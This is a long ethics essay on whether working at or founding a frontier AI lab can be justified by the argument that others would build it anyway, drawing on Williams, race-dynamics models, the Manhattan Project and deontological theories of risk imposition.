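Bernard Williams had described a similar scientist, George, two years earlier in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor and he can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, which is a strain because they have small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will still exist and the job will go to a rival with no such scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

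A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams objects that this treats George's opposition to the weapons as just one more feeling to weigh. He argues that people's deepest commitments make their actions their own. If George must abandon these commitments whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, he loses his integrity, meaning his wholeness as a person who acts from his own convictions. Williams also thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do when we refuse, so George's rival would be responsible for whatever the rival achieves in the laboratory.

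Glover answered Williams with another of Williams's own examples. A traveller arrives in a small South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and learns that the soldiers will free nineteen of them if he shoots the other one himself. Williams claims only that it isn't obvious the traveller should accept, not that he must refuse. Glover thinks the traveller should shoot. If he refuses because he can't bring himself to kill, a good trait has too much influence on him. If he has read Williams and refuses in order to keep his integrity, when he could have saved nineteen people, he cares too much about his own virtue. Glover suggests that people resist this conclusion because they confuse admiring someone's character with approving of what he does.

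George has a better case for refusing than the traveller does, even on consequentialist grounds. The traveller can see the captives, but George has to trust a prediction, made by a man who wants him to take the job, about how hard a stranger will work. George would also have to act against his convictions every working day, and do it well enough to keep his post, whereas the traveller has to do so only once.

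Williams's objection would apply even if someone else were certain to build the AI. But it gives a reason to refuse only to people whose commitments conflict with the work. If Samuel Marks's deepest commitment is to his safety research, integrity may be a reason for him to stay at Anthropic, while for someone like Coxon it is a reason to leave.

### How complete is replacement?

Williams stipulates that George's rival would take the job, but real job markets are more complicated. *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, argues that when one more person is willing to work in an industry, the number of jobs in an ordinary competitive market rises by between zero and one. The newcomer pushes pay down very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers go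 elsewhere.

The balance depends on elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to changes in pay. If a 1% fall in pay leads employers to hire 1% more people, the size of the demand elasticity, d, is 1. If the same fall leads 3% of workers to leave, the supply elasticity, s, is 3. One extra willing worker then raises total employment by d/(d + s), which here is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter of a worker.

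Suppose 10,000 people do the job. On average, the newcomer lowers pay by 0.0025%, employers create a quarter of a job in response, and three-quarters of a worker leaves. Usually no employer reacts to one more applicant, but occasionally one more changes an employer's decision.

Economists rarely know the elasticities for a particular industry. One study of nurses estimated the supply elasticity facing a single hospital at up to 3.8, and a later one estimated it at 0.1. If d were 1, an extra worker would add about a fifth of a job at the higher figure and nine-tenths at the lower. 80,000 Hours therefore offers only rough guesses. An extra worker probably adds less than half a job in banking, where people can easily move to other work. She adds almost no jobs where regulators fix the number of training places, as they did for British doctors at the time. She may add nearly a whole job in highly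 specialised roles that employers struggle to fill.

Workers at frontier labs probably range from nearly irreplaceable to easily replaced. A senior researcher with rare skills is hard to replace, which is presumably why labs compete so fiercely for such people. A junior applicant may be one of hundreds who could do the job equally well, and if the lab has a fixed number of posts, turning it down changes little. But counting jobs leaves out how good the workers are and where displaced people go, which could be a rival lab. And even if someone else would eventually have had the same idea, a researcher may have brought it forward by six months.

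Replaceability reduces the good a person does as well as the harm, so she can't use it to discount only the harm. The hypothetical researcher in the previous section added 800 expected deaths through her capability work and averted 2,400 through her safety work, assuming nobody else would have done her work. Suppose instead that her joining adds only a quarter of a worker to the field, and that the people she displaces would have done the same mix of work. She then adds 200 expected deaths and averts 600.

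The two figures change by different amounts if her replacement would be a different kind of worker. If the others would do her capability work but none of her safety work, she adds 200 expected deaths by taking the job and averts the full 2,400. George's older colleague reasons in the same way when he says that the rival would be keener. But the same reasoning counts against a researcher who is exceptionally good at capability work, because anyone who took her place would add less to the danger.

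### What the excuse does to people

Experiments suggest that people behave differently when they think their own choice won't decide the outcome. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech had participants choose between receiving money and saving mice. In one condition, each person decided alone about a single mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time, and all eight mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money when they were in a group.

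This doesn't prove they were reasoning badly. Suppose each member of the group is as likely to refuse as to agree. One person's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, which has a 1 in 128 chance of happening. Refusing would then save all eight mice, so on average it saves a sixteenth of a mouse, compared with a whole mouse for someone who decides alone. A consequentialist might reasonably refuse when alone and take the money in the group. But if all eight reason this way, all eight mice die, and each person can correctly say that her own refusal wouldn't have saved them.

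Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the replacement excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) by examining whether people would act more selfishly if another participant could take the selfish action instead. People didn't use the excuse when a social norm already condemned the action, but they were more inclined to use it when no norm existed.

Working at a frontier lab probably belongs to the second group. Some people think it's unforgivable, others think it's the most important job in the world, and no settled norm forbids it. If behaviour in the laboratory game carries over, the excuse should be especially tempting there. The game's result also supports Glover's point about moral climate, since people who refuse publicly may help create a norm that makes the excuse less persuasive to the next applicant.

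### Should the careful developer lead?

Founders apply the same argument to whole companies. They say AI is coming anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to lead than a careless one. Sam Altman made this case to Elon Musk in May 2015, in an email that later came out in court. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic later presented itself as the more careful alternative to OpenAI.

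*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have said a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

A careful company improves matters only if the benefit of its care exceeds the harm of adding another competitor. Suppose a careless company would build superintelligence with a 30% chance of catastrophe and a careful one with a 20% chance. The careful company enters the race and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If nobody hurried as a result, the overall risk would fall from 30% to about 26.7%. But competition makes both companies hurry. If haste adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to each company's risk, the careful company has raised the overall risk by entering.

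The calculation also assumes that only the first system matters. If the careless company can finish its system six months later, with the same 30% risk, the careful company has achieved little by finishing first unless it uses those six months to make the second system safer or stop it. So a founder who relies on this argument should be able to explain what her company would do with its lead.

### How a race wears away caution

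The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

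Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up will therefore overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that and still win. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%, and if enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be perfectly safe.

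Extra teams make disaster more likely because they tend to reduce the leading team's lead over the runner-up. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

In this model, a researcher who joins the leading team makes the world safer, because a longer lead gives that team more room for caution. Joining the runner-up makes the world more dangerous, and founding a new company is usually harmful. But the model gives every team the same attitude to safety, and founders of careful companies deny that they share their rivals' attitude. The model also assumes that a leader uses its advantage to improve safety, whereas a real company might use it to release products sooner.

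Later models disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe could stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe would be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The size of the catastrophe could be irrelevant to a company's decision if a rival would launch an equally dangerous system tomorrow, because everyone would face the same danger whether or not the company launched its own today. So even a lab that greatly fears extinction may keep going if it's convinced that others will. But the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal if holding back would lower the total risk.

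### Does the excuse create the race?

That conviction may be partly self-fulfilling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the usual picture of two countries deciding whether to race to AGI. Higher numbers are better, and each number is the outcome for the country making the choice:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if they both hold back (a payoff of 3 each) than if they both race (2 each). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

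Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the values assigned to racing are too high. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste increases several risks, including loss of control, misuse and a preventive war. Haste also gives researchers less time to learn from each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaces it. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Its lead might be too small, and its rivals could steal its model or attack its data centres.

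Even on the revised numbers, though, racing is never worse than holding back. The result is the same if the rival holds back (3 either way) and better if the rival races (1 rather than 0), so a country that took its rival's behaviour as fixed would still have some reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race whatever the country did. They consider that unrealistic, because a country that races persuades its rival that it has to race too.

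Suppose the rival will certainly race if we do. Racing is then worth 1 to us. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival follows our example and 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is better if the chance of the rival following is more than one in three. On the original numbers, the chance would have to be more than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, but the example shows how much depends on whether our restraint would lead the rival to hold back too.

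Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, also model two states. Each can pause or can race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending mainly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning, and on how far ahead the leader is, they find four possible situations. The excuse fares differently in each:

- Both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause. Here the excuse is false.
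- Both fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, so they race. Here it's true.
- Each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The excuse is true only while both believe it.
- The leader would rather pause, but the state that is behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. The leader can use the excuse honestly, but its rival can't.

The temptation to cut corners is greatest when two competitors are nearly level, but falling behind also seems to increase it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race resorted to unsafe development when they fell behind.

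The third situation is the most troubling for people who use the excuse in public, because each time they repeat it, they give the other side a reason to believe it. People can also use talk of a race to block rules that might end the race. OpenAI has opposed some regulation, including restrictions on its use of copyrighted material, arguing that it would hurt America's chances against China. A company that makes this argument has a weaker claim to be a reluctant participant in the race.

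### When similar people choose together

Some decision theorists think that people can have reason to hold back even if their choice influences nobody. Imagine playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You can't communicate, but your copy will reason as you do and make the same choice. Either you both race and get 2 each, or you both hold back and get 3 each, so you should hold back. Critics reply that your choice can't cause your copy to do anything, and that whatever your copy does, you would be better off racing. The heads of AI labs aren't copies of one another, but they read the same research, hire similar people and often defend themselves with the same argument. If one of them decides to carry on because the others will, she should expect the others to be reasoning the same way.

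Carlsmith accepts in a footnote that this idea might imply that Anthropic should follow whatever policy it would want everyone in the race to follow. But he says that some of the others have beliefs and intentions that would make them continue whatever anyone else did, and that their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's in the right way. Anthropic therefore can't assume that they would stop if it did. Under some decision theories, Anthropic might have reason to follow the policy such people would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

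This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one lab's restraint would amount to everyone's. It is weaker if the labs that reason alike are the leading ones. Suppose three leading labs would all stop for the same reasons while several smaller ones carried on. The smaller labs would no longer have anyone to copy, and catching up is usually easier than pushing forward, so they might still reach superintelligence, but perhaps years later. The leading labs would then have to weigh the value of those years against the danger of handing the lead to the least cautious developers.

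The same thing can happen within a single job market. Suppose five people who fear superintelligence apply for a post in capability research, and each would accept it because one of the other four would. Each is right about the other four, but the lab can fill the post only because they all think this way. They could talk to each other and agree to refuse, which requires no unusual decision theory. If a sixth applicant had no such fears, the lab could still fill the post, but their refusal would slow it down if he were less able than they were.

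### The excuse in 2026

In 2026 builders began to talk to each other in public about slowing down. In July the staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow everyone down together. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, companies coordinate the pace of progress and governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk, who runs a competing lab, posted that Amodei was right.

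Others resisted. In an August essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. President Trump's view was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

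These statements make it harder for the labs to use each other as an excuse. If Anthropic believes Altman, it can't say OpenAI would race regardless, and the same applies to OpenAI if it believes Anthropic. They may not believe each other, though, because it is easy to support a slowdown that hasn't started. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, so evaluators who can see inside several labs might help. But without an agreement, transparency could backfire, because teams in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors take more risks when they know how close their rivals are.

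The excuse that someone else would build it anyway now depends on Meta, China and perhaps some smaller developers. Meta may not press ahead regardless. When Zuckerberg played down the need for a general slowdown, he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues, although that could change if the United States behaves as if China were.

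Trump is a more serious obstacle, because an agreement between companies would be much stronger if the American government enforced it. At the end of September he and six technology companies, including Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it doesn't include an agreement to slow down.

By the autumn of 2026, the excuse that someone else would build it anyway had become weaker, though not false, and it was easier to tell who was using it sincerely. A company that keeps building AI only because others would do so should want that to change. It can publish the conditions under which it would slow down, accept inspection, and support rules that bind both it and its competitors. A researcher can promise to stop capability work if enough of her counterparts promise the same. Someone who would refuse such commitments even if her rivals made them has some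 other reason for building AI, and ought to defend that reason instead.

### The German bomb

The scientists who built the atomic bomb also used this excuse, but their rival, Germany, turned out to have given up. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, worked from 1935 to 1942 to get research on a bomb under way, as Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* recounts. By 1939 he feared above all that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool, had the same fear. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled reasoning that if Hitler might get a bomb, the Allies needed one to deter him from using it.

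Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the American laboratory where the Allies designed the bomb, in early 1944. That March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Towards the end of the year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb programme. He no longer had a reason to be there, so he asked to leave, and by the end of December he was on his way back to Britain.

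Rotblat's departure had little effect at the time by Glover's standards. The Americans tested a bomb seven months later, and he could hardly influence his colleagues by example because he had agreed not to tell them why he was going. He became influential later as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. He also came to doubt the reasoning that had taken him to Los Alamos, since he thought Hitler might well have used a bomb in his last days regardless of the retaliation.

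Rotblat could leave when his justification no longer held because he knew what it was and noticed when the facts changed. A builder who relies on the same justification today ought to decide in advance what would end it. Carlsmith partly does this when he says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone. But leaving doesn't undo the work, because, as Philosophy Now points out, a weapon's design outlasts the emergency that justified it, and the same is true of methods for training AI.

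Nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed. The most common reason they gave him was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and left the question of how to control it for afterwards. Others agreed that the project should have stopped once the German threat disappeared, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

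Szilard went on working at the project's laboratory in Chicago. In July 1945 he and about seventy other scientists there signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, called a meeting there to discuss what the bomb would do to civilisation, and then carried on with the work. Decades later he said he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany surrendered.

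## Does a duty not to harm forbid imposing this risk on others?

A duty not to harm probably does forbid a company from imposing a 10% risk of extinction on everyone, but it is much harder to show that it forbids one employee's share of the work. Most deontologists think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two. So a deontologist can accept that a lab's work has good expected outcomes, or that a worse lab would take its place, and still object to the work. But staff at a frontier lab are risking other people's lives, not planning to kill anyone, and deontologists have long found it difficult to say when imposing a risk is wrong.

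### From killing to the risk of killing

Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever good would come of it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how a rule like this should apply to an act that may or may not break it. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, nobody may drive, because any journey might kill a pedestrian. A similar rule against punishing the innocent would close every criminal court, since no court can be completely certain of guilt. If the rule forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it forbids almost nothing. It would even allow someone to load one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spin the cylinder and fire at a stranger's head, since the stranger will probably survive.

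The obvious compromise is a threshold. The benefits of an act, however large, can justify its risk only if its chance of killing an innocent person is below some limit. That would allow driving but forbid playing Russian roulette on someone else, which has a one-in-six chance of killing them. A lab whose own staff put the chance of killing everyone at 10% looks much more like the roulette player than the driver.

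Deontologists then have to say where the limit is. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from the hard-to-reject principle that we should never choose an option if an alternative has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. He imagines someone with tickets to a game who may have promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend paint her house. On a strict view of promises, keeping one is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. Going to the game then violates the principle if the chance that he made the promise is 50% or more, so he must paint, but he may go if the chance is lower.

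A limit of 50% is far too permissive for killing. Tarsney agrees that a judge shouldn't stop worrying about punishing the innocent just because there is a 49% chance that she is doing so. He treats his result as a minimum requirement, which deontologists may have other reasons to make stricter. Anyone who builds superintelligence while thinking it more likely than not to kill everyone fails to meet even this minimum.

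### Compton's limit

The physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory, reportedly set a far stricter limit. By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran Los Alamos, had considered that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and he and Compton discussed the danger. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Compton later said he had approved the first test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were "slightly less" than one in three million.

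The evidence for this number is weak. It comes from a feature that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* in 1959, 14 years after the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* credits that feature with making the scenario public. Retellings also disagree about the limit. According to *forestalling atmospheric ignition*, Compton wanted all work on the bomb to stop if there was even the slightest chance of catastrophe. Writers on AI often quote the limit as three in a million, nine times as high as one in three million.

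The physicists who studied the question may not have produced a probability. Six months before the test, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski concluded that a self-propagating chain of reactions was unlikely to start. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said the calculations showed it to be "incredibly impossible". So the story is decent evidence that Compton took the danger seriously, but it does little to show that anyone held the project to a numerical limit.

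Hubinger's 10% is 300,000 times one in three million and more than 30,000 times three in a million, so the difference between the two older figures hardly matters here. Compton also told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it, he thought that even the worst possible rival couldn't justify this kind of risk. Yet according to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer continued because they feared a German bomb, and tried to calculate the risk as they worked.

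### Small risks that add up

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), raises an objection to even a strict limit. In its example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a marksman shoots that skier first. The marksman may kill a skier who is trying to murder the people below, but not one who is unaware of the danger, and he can't be sure which kind either skier is.

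Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one. But if he shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, which is over the limit. So he may shoot each skier but not both, which seems absurd.

Something similar happens in a large company. Suppose the limit on the risk of killing everyone is 0.01%, and 10,000 employees each add 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Each employee adds a tenth of the limit, but together they add 10 percentage points, a thousand times the limit. Unlike the marksman, no employee performs several permissible acts that add up to a forbidden one. But a company can act only through its employees, so the limit would forbid the company from doing something while permitting every employee to help do it. Whether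 each employee also shares responsibility for the whole is a question about complicity.

A company could exploit this. A company that promised never to release a model with more than a 0.1% chance of causing extinction could keep its promise for 100 models and still run a total risk of about 9.5%.

Tarsney replies to Jackson and Smith that each choice should be judged separately. He argues that deontologists already do this when they refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. If the marksman may shoot each skier, he may shoot both, even with a single bullet, because he is still making two choices. But if he can only shoot both or neither, he faces one choice with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, and he must let the avalanches happen. Tarsney admits it is extremely counterintuitive that the marksman may kill both skiers only if he could have killed them separately.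 The same view would forbid a frontier lab's chief executive from approving a programme with a 10% risk all at once, but would permit approving it in small enough instalments.

A limit on probability alone also ignores how many people would die. An employee who adds 0.001 percentage points to the risk of extinction adds 80,000 expected deaths, which nobody would call negligible in any other job. She also can't safely ignore small chances. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the result depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. If a 10% risk of extinction consists of a thousand different scenarios with a 0.01% chance each, someone who dismisses each scenario as too unlikely ends up dismissing the whole risk.

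### Roulette and toast

Spreading a risk over many people also causes problems for thresholds. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, discusses a landowner who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold is between those figures, he may use the river but not the pond, although using the river has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

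Smith's solution is to look at the kind of risk as well as its size. Making toast carries a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Playing Russian roulette on someone could be equally safe if the revolver were picked at random from a huge collection in which only one was loaded. The shooter would still wrong the person he fired at, and a bystander could rightly stop him by force, whereas nobody may break a man's fingers to stop him making toast. Smith thinks the difference is whether the harm would need a special explanation. If making toast killed someone, people would ask about faulty wiring or a gas leak, but if the gun went off, nothing would need explaining, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. Smith says a harm carries a high normic risk when it would need little explanation, and he argues that people have a right not to face such a risk, however low the probability.

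If Marks is right that developers have no way to robustly align their systems, a superintelligence that escaped control would need no special explanation. A lab that built one would then be playing roulette in Smith's sense, even if it had good reason to think an escape was unlikely. Someone who thinks extinction would take a long series of freak accidents can regard the same lab as making toast. One employee's work could contribute to a catastrophe only through the decisions of thousands of other people, which may also make it closer to making toast, but she should expect those decisions at a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

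### Consent and fair shares

Imposing a risk on someone is often permissible because they have agreed to it. A surgeon may perform an operation with a 10% chance of killing the patient if the patient consents. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery, but nobody has asked the 8 billion people it would put at risk for their consent.

A lab couldn't get everyone's consent. Young children can't give it, and the lab can't exempt people who refuse from the risk. A rule that required unanimous agreement would also let one person stop any airport or power station. Societies usually avoid this problem by letting governments decide, and an elected government may license a nuclear plant near people who voted against it. A licence would partly answer Coxon's complaint that private companies are launching the gamble. But an American licence would come from a government that more than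 95% of the people at risk can't vote for.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, appeals to Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means. It argues that even a 1% risk would be intolerable, since nobody would let a child experiment with a device that had a 1% chance of killing. The comparison is good, but Kant's principle fits less well. A lab that experimented on unwilling people would be using them as a means, but it would gain nothing from a bystander's death in a catastrophe. The bystander can object instead that the lab risked her life without her agreement.

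People also accept risks from one another when everyone gets a fair share of the benefits. Most people who might die in a car accident also travel by car, so they impose similar risks on each other and get the same convenience. The small number of people who build AI impose its risk on everyone, including themselves, but they also get salaries, shares and influence. A lab could share its profits or provide cheap medicine, but only if the gamble succeeded.

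Compensation also helps justify ordinary risks. Driving is acceptable to people who lose out from it partly because a driver who injures someone can pay damages. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines when people could justify such useful but risky activities to each other. But a lab that caused extinction couldn't compensate anyone.

### Justifying the risk to each person

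Contractualism, a view developed mainly by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, offers another way to judge a risk that nobody has consented to. It holds that an act is right if it can be justified to each person, meaning that it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. The strongest individual complaint decides the matter, and complaints can't be added together across people, so a lab can't justify one person's death by small benefits to a billion others.

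Contractualists disagree about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome is known. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, favours judging them beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses an example of Frick's in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death.

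If a million children got the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 would die, and their complaint would be stronger than that of any child left with a paralysed leg by the other vaccine. So a contractualist who judges by outcomes chooses the vaccine that paralyses. But before the vaccination, each child has only a small chance of dying, and the riskier vaccine is in every child's interest. A doctor with a single patient would choose it for her, and Frick thinks the choice shouldn't change because there are a million patients.

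To apply Frick's approach to AI, suppose a superintelligence would either give everyone five extra years of life or kill everyone immediately. Without the AI, a 20-year-old expects to live 60 more years and an 80-year-old expects to live eight more.

| Chance of extinction | 20-year-old's expected years | 80-year-old's expected years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 8 |
| 5% | 61.75 | 12.35 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 11.7 |
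| 20% | 52 | 10.4 |

At a 5% risk, the gamble is in both people's interests, so on Frick's view the lab can justify it to each of them. At 10%, the 20-year-old loses a year and a half if the lab goes ahead, but the 80-year-old loses 3.7 years if it holds back, so the 80-year-old has the stronger complaint. At 20%, the 20-year-old's complaint is much stronger. If complaints depend only on how many years people lose, the lab may go ahead up to a risk of about 13%. If the lab must not make anyone worse off, the limit is just under 8%.

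Judging by outcomes is harder in this case. If a million children get the riskier vaccine, at least one is virtually certain to die from it, whereas a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction will probably kill nobody. But if the world permitted 20 such gambles, the chance of extinction would be about 88%, so a principle that allows them would almost certainly lead to deaths. On the other hand, someone who dies of a cancer that AI would have cured loses as much as someone killed by AI.

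Rüger objects that Frick lets too much depend on ignorance. In one of his cases, a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weak. A bystander must choose whether the villain kills the hostage in the weak box or disfigures the other 25. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist saves that person, because death is much worse than disfigurement. If the boxes are opaque instead, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Disfigurement would take away a twentieth of the value of a healthy life, so each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain kills. On Frick's view, the bystander must then let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make a difference.

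This isn't much of a problem for judging extinction, since everyone would be a victim, but it matters more for smaller disasters. If a model helped a terrorist release a pathogen that killed a million people, nobody could have identified the victims beforehand, and Frick's approach would let the lab discount each person's complaint to a tiny fraction of its full strength.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* offers another way to limit this discount, proposing that contractualists discount complaints only by objective risk, not by risk that merely reflects ignorance. Much of Hubinger's 10% may reflect such ignorance. If today's methods are already bound to produce an AI that kills everyone, or bound not to, and nobody knows which, then on this view the lab can't reassure people that it exposed them only to a one-in-ten chance.

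### Foreseen but not intended

Builders might also defend themselves by saying that they don't intend any harm. The doctrine of double effect is the view that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible where the same harm, intended, would not be. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some civilians nearby will probably die. Many people think he acts permissibly, but that a pilot who bombs the same number of civilians to spread terror does not. Versions of the doctrine differ, but a demanding one has these conditions:

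- The act isn't wrong in itself.
- The person doesn't intend the harm.
- The harm isn't the means by which the good result comes about.
- The good result is important enough to justify the harm.
- No safer route would achieve the same good.

A frontier lab easily meets the conditions about intention. Training a model isn't wrong in itself, nobody at the lab wants extinction, and any cures would come from the AI's research, not from anyone's death. But innocent intentions don't count for much when the risk is large. Martin Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk Russian roulette on someone in return for a slice of toast. He only wants the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who plays for the thrill of endangering a life.

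Proportionality is harder for the lab to satisfy. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) cites a report that American planners of air strikes try to keep the chance of seriously wounding or killing non-combatants below one in ten. Hubinger's lowest estimate is also one in ten, but it applies to everyone on Earth rather than the few people near a target. As in Jones's models, the risk is easier to justify if AI would lengthen lives as well as make people richer. Even so, a deontologist can require the benefits to outweigh the risk by a large margin, because the people AI would cure are not all the same people who would have lived long lives without it.

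The lab has most trouble showing that there is no safer route, since an agreement between labs to slow down might be one. It can reply that no lab can make such an agreement alone. This would be a fair reply from a lab that did everything else it could, by testing its systems thoroughly, refusing to rush releases, and pressing for the agreement it says it needs. But the reply wouldn't justify work whose benefits the lab could get more safely, for instance if a specialised drug-design system could produce the same cures as a general superintelligence.

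The doctrine of double effect once seemed to let absolutists avoid the problem of risk. The pilot can't know whether he will kill civilians, but he can know that he doesn't intend to, so he could follow an absolute ban on intended killing. Huemer replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions, since some might be unconscious. If a catastrophe did happen, it would also matter how much risk the lab had taken. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, argues that riskier killings of innocent people are worse than less risky ones, because they show more disrespect for the victims and do more to undermine their security.

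### Causing harm and letting it happen

Most deontologists also think the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to save them. Pushing a child into a pond is worse than walking past a drowning child, although both are terrible. Critics of strict limits on risk often reject this distinction. In a discussion of vaccines, Healthy Debate objects that a ban on imposing risk ignores the risks people impose by doing nothing.

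For AI, doing nothing means letting people die of causes that better medicine might prevent. If the distinction between causing and allowing harm holds, a lab that refuses to risk other people's lives isn't responsible for those deaths in the way it would be for deaths it caused. In the example with the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old, the younger person's complaint about the danger would count for more than the older person's complaint about going without help. The largest permissible risk would then be closer to 8% than to 13%.

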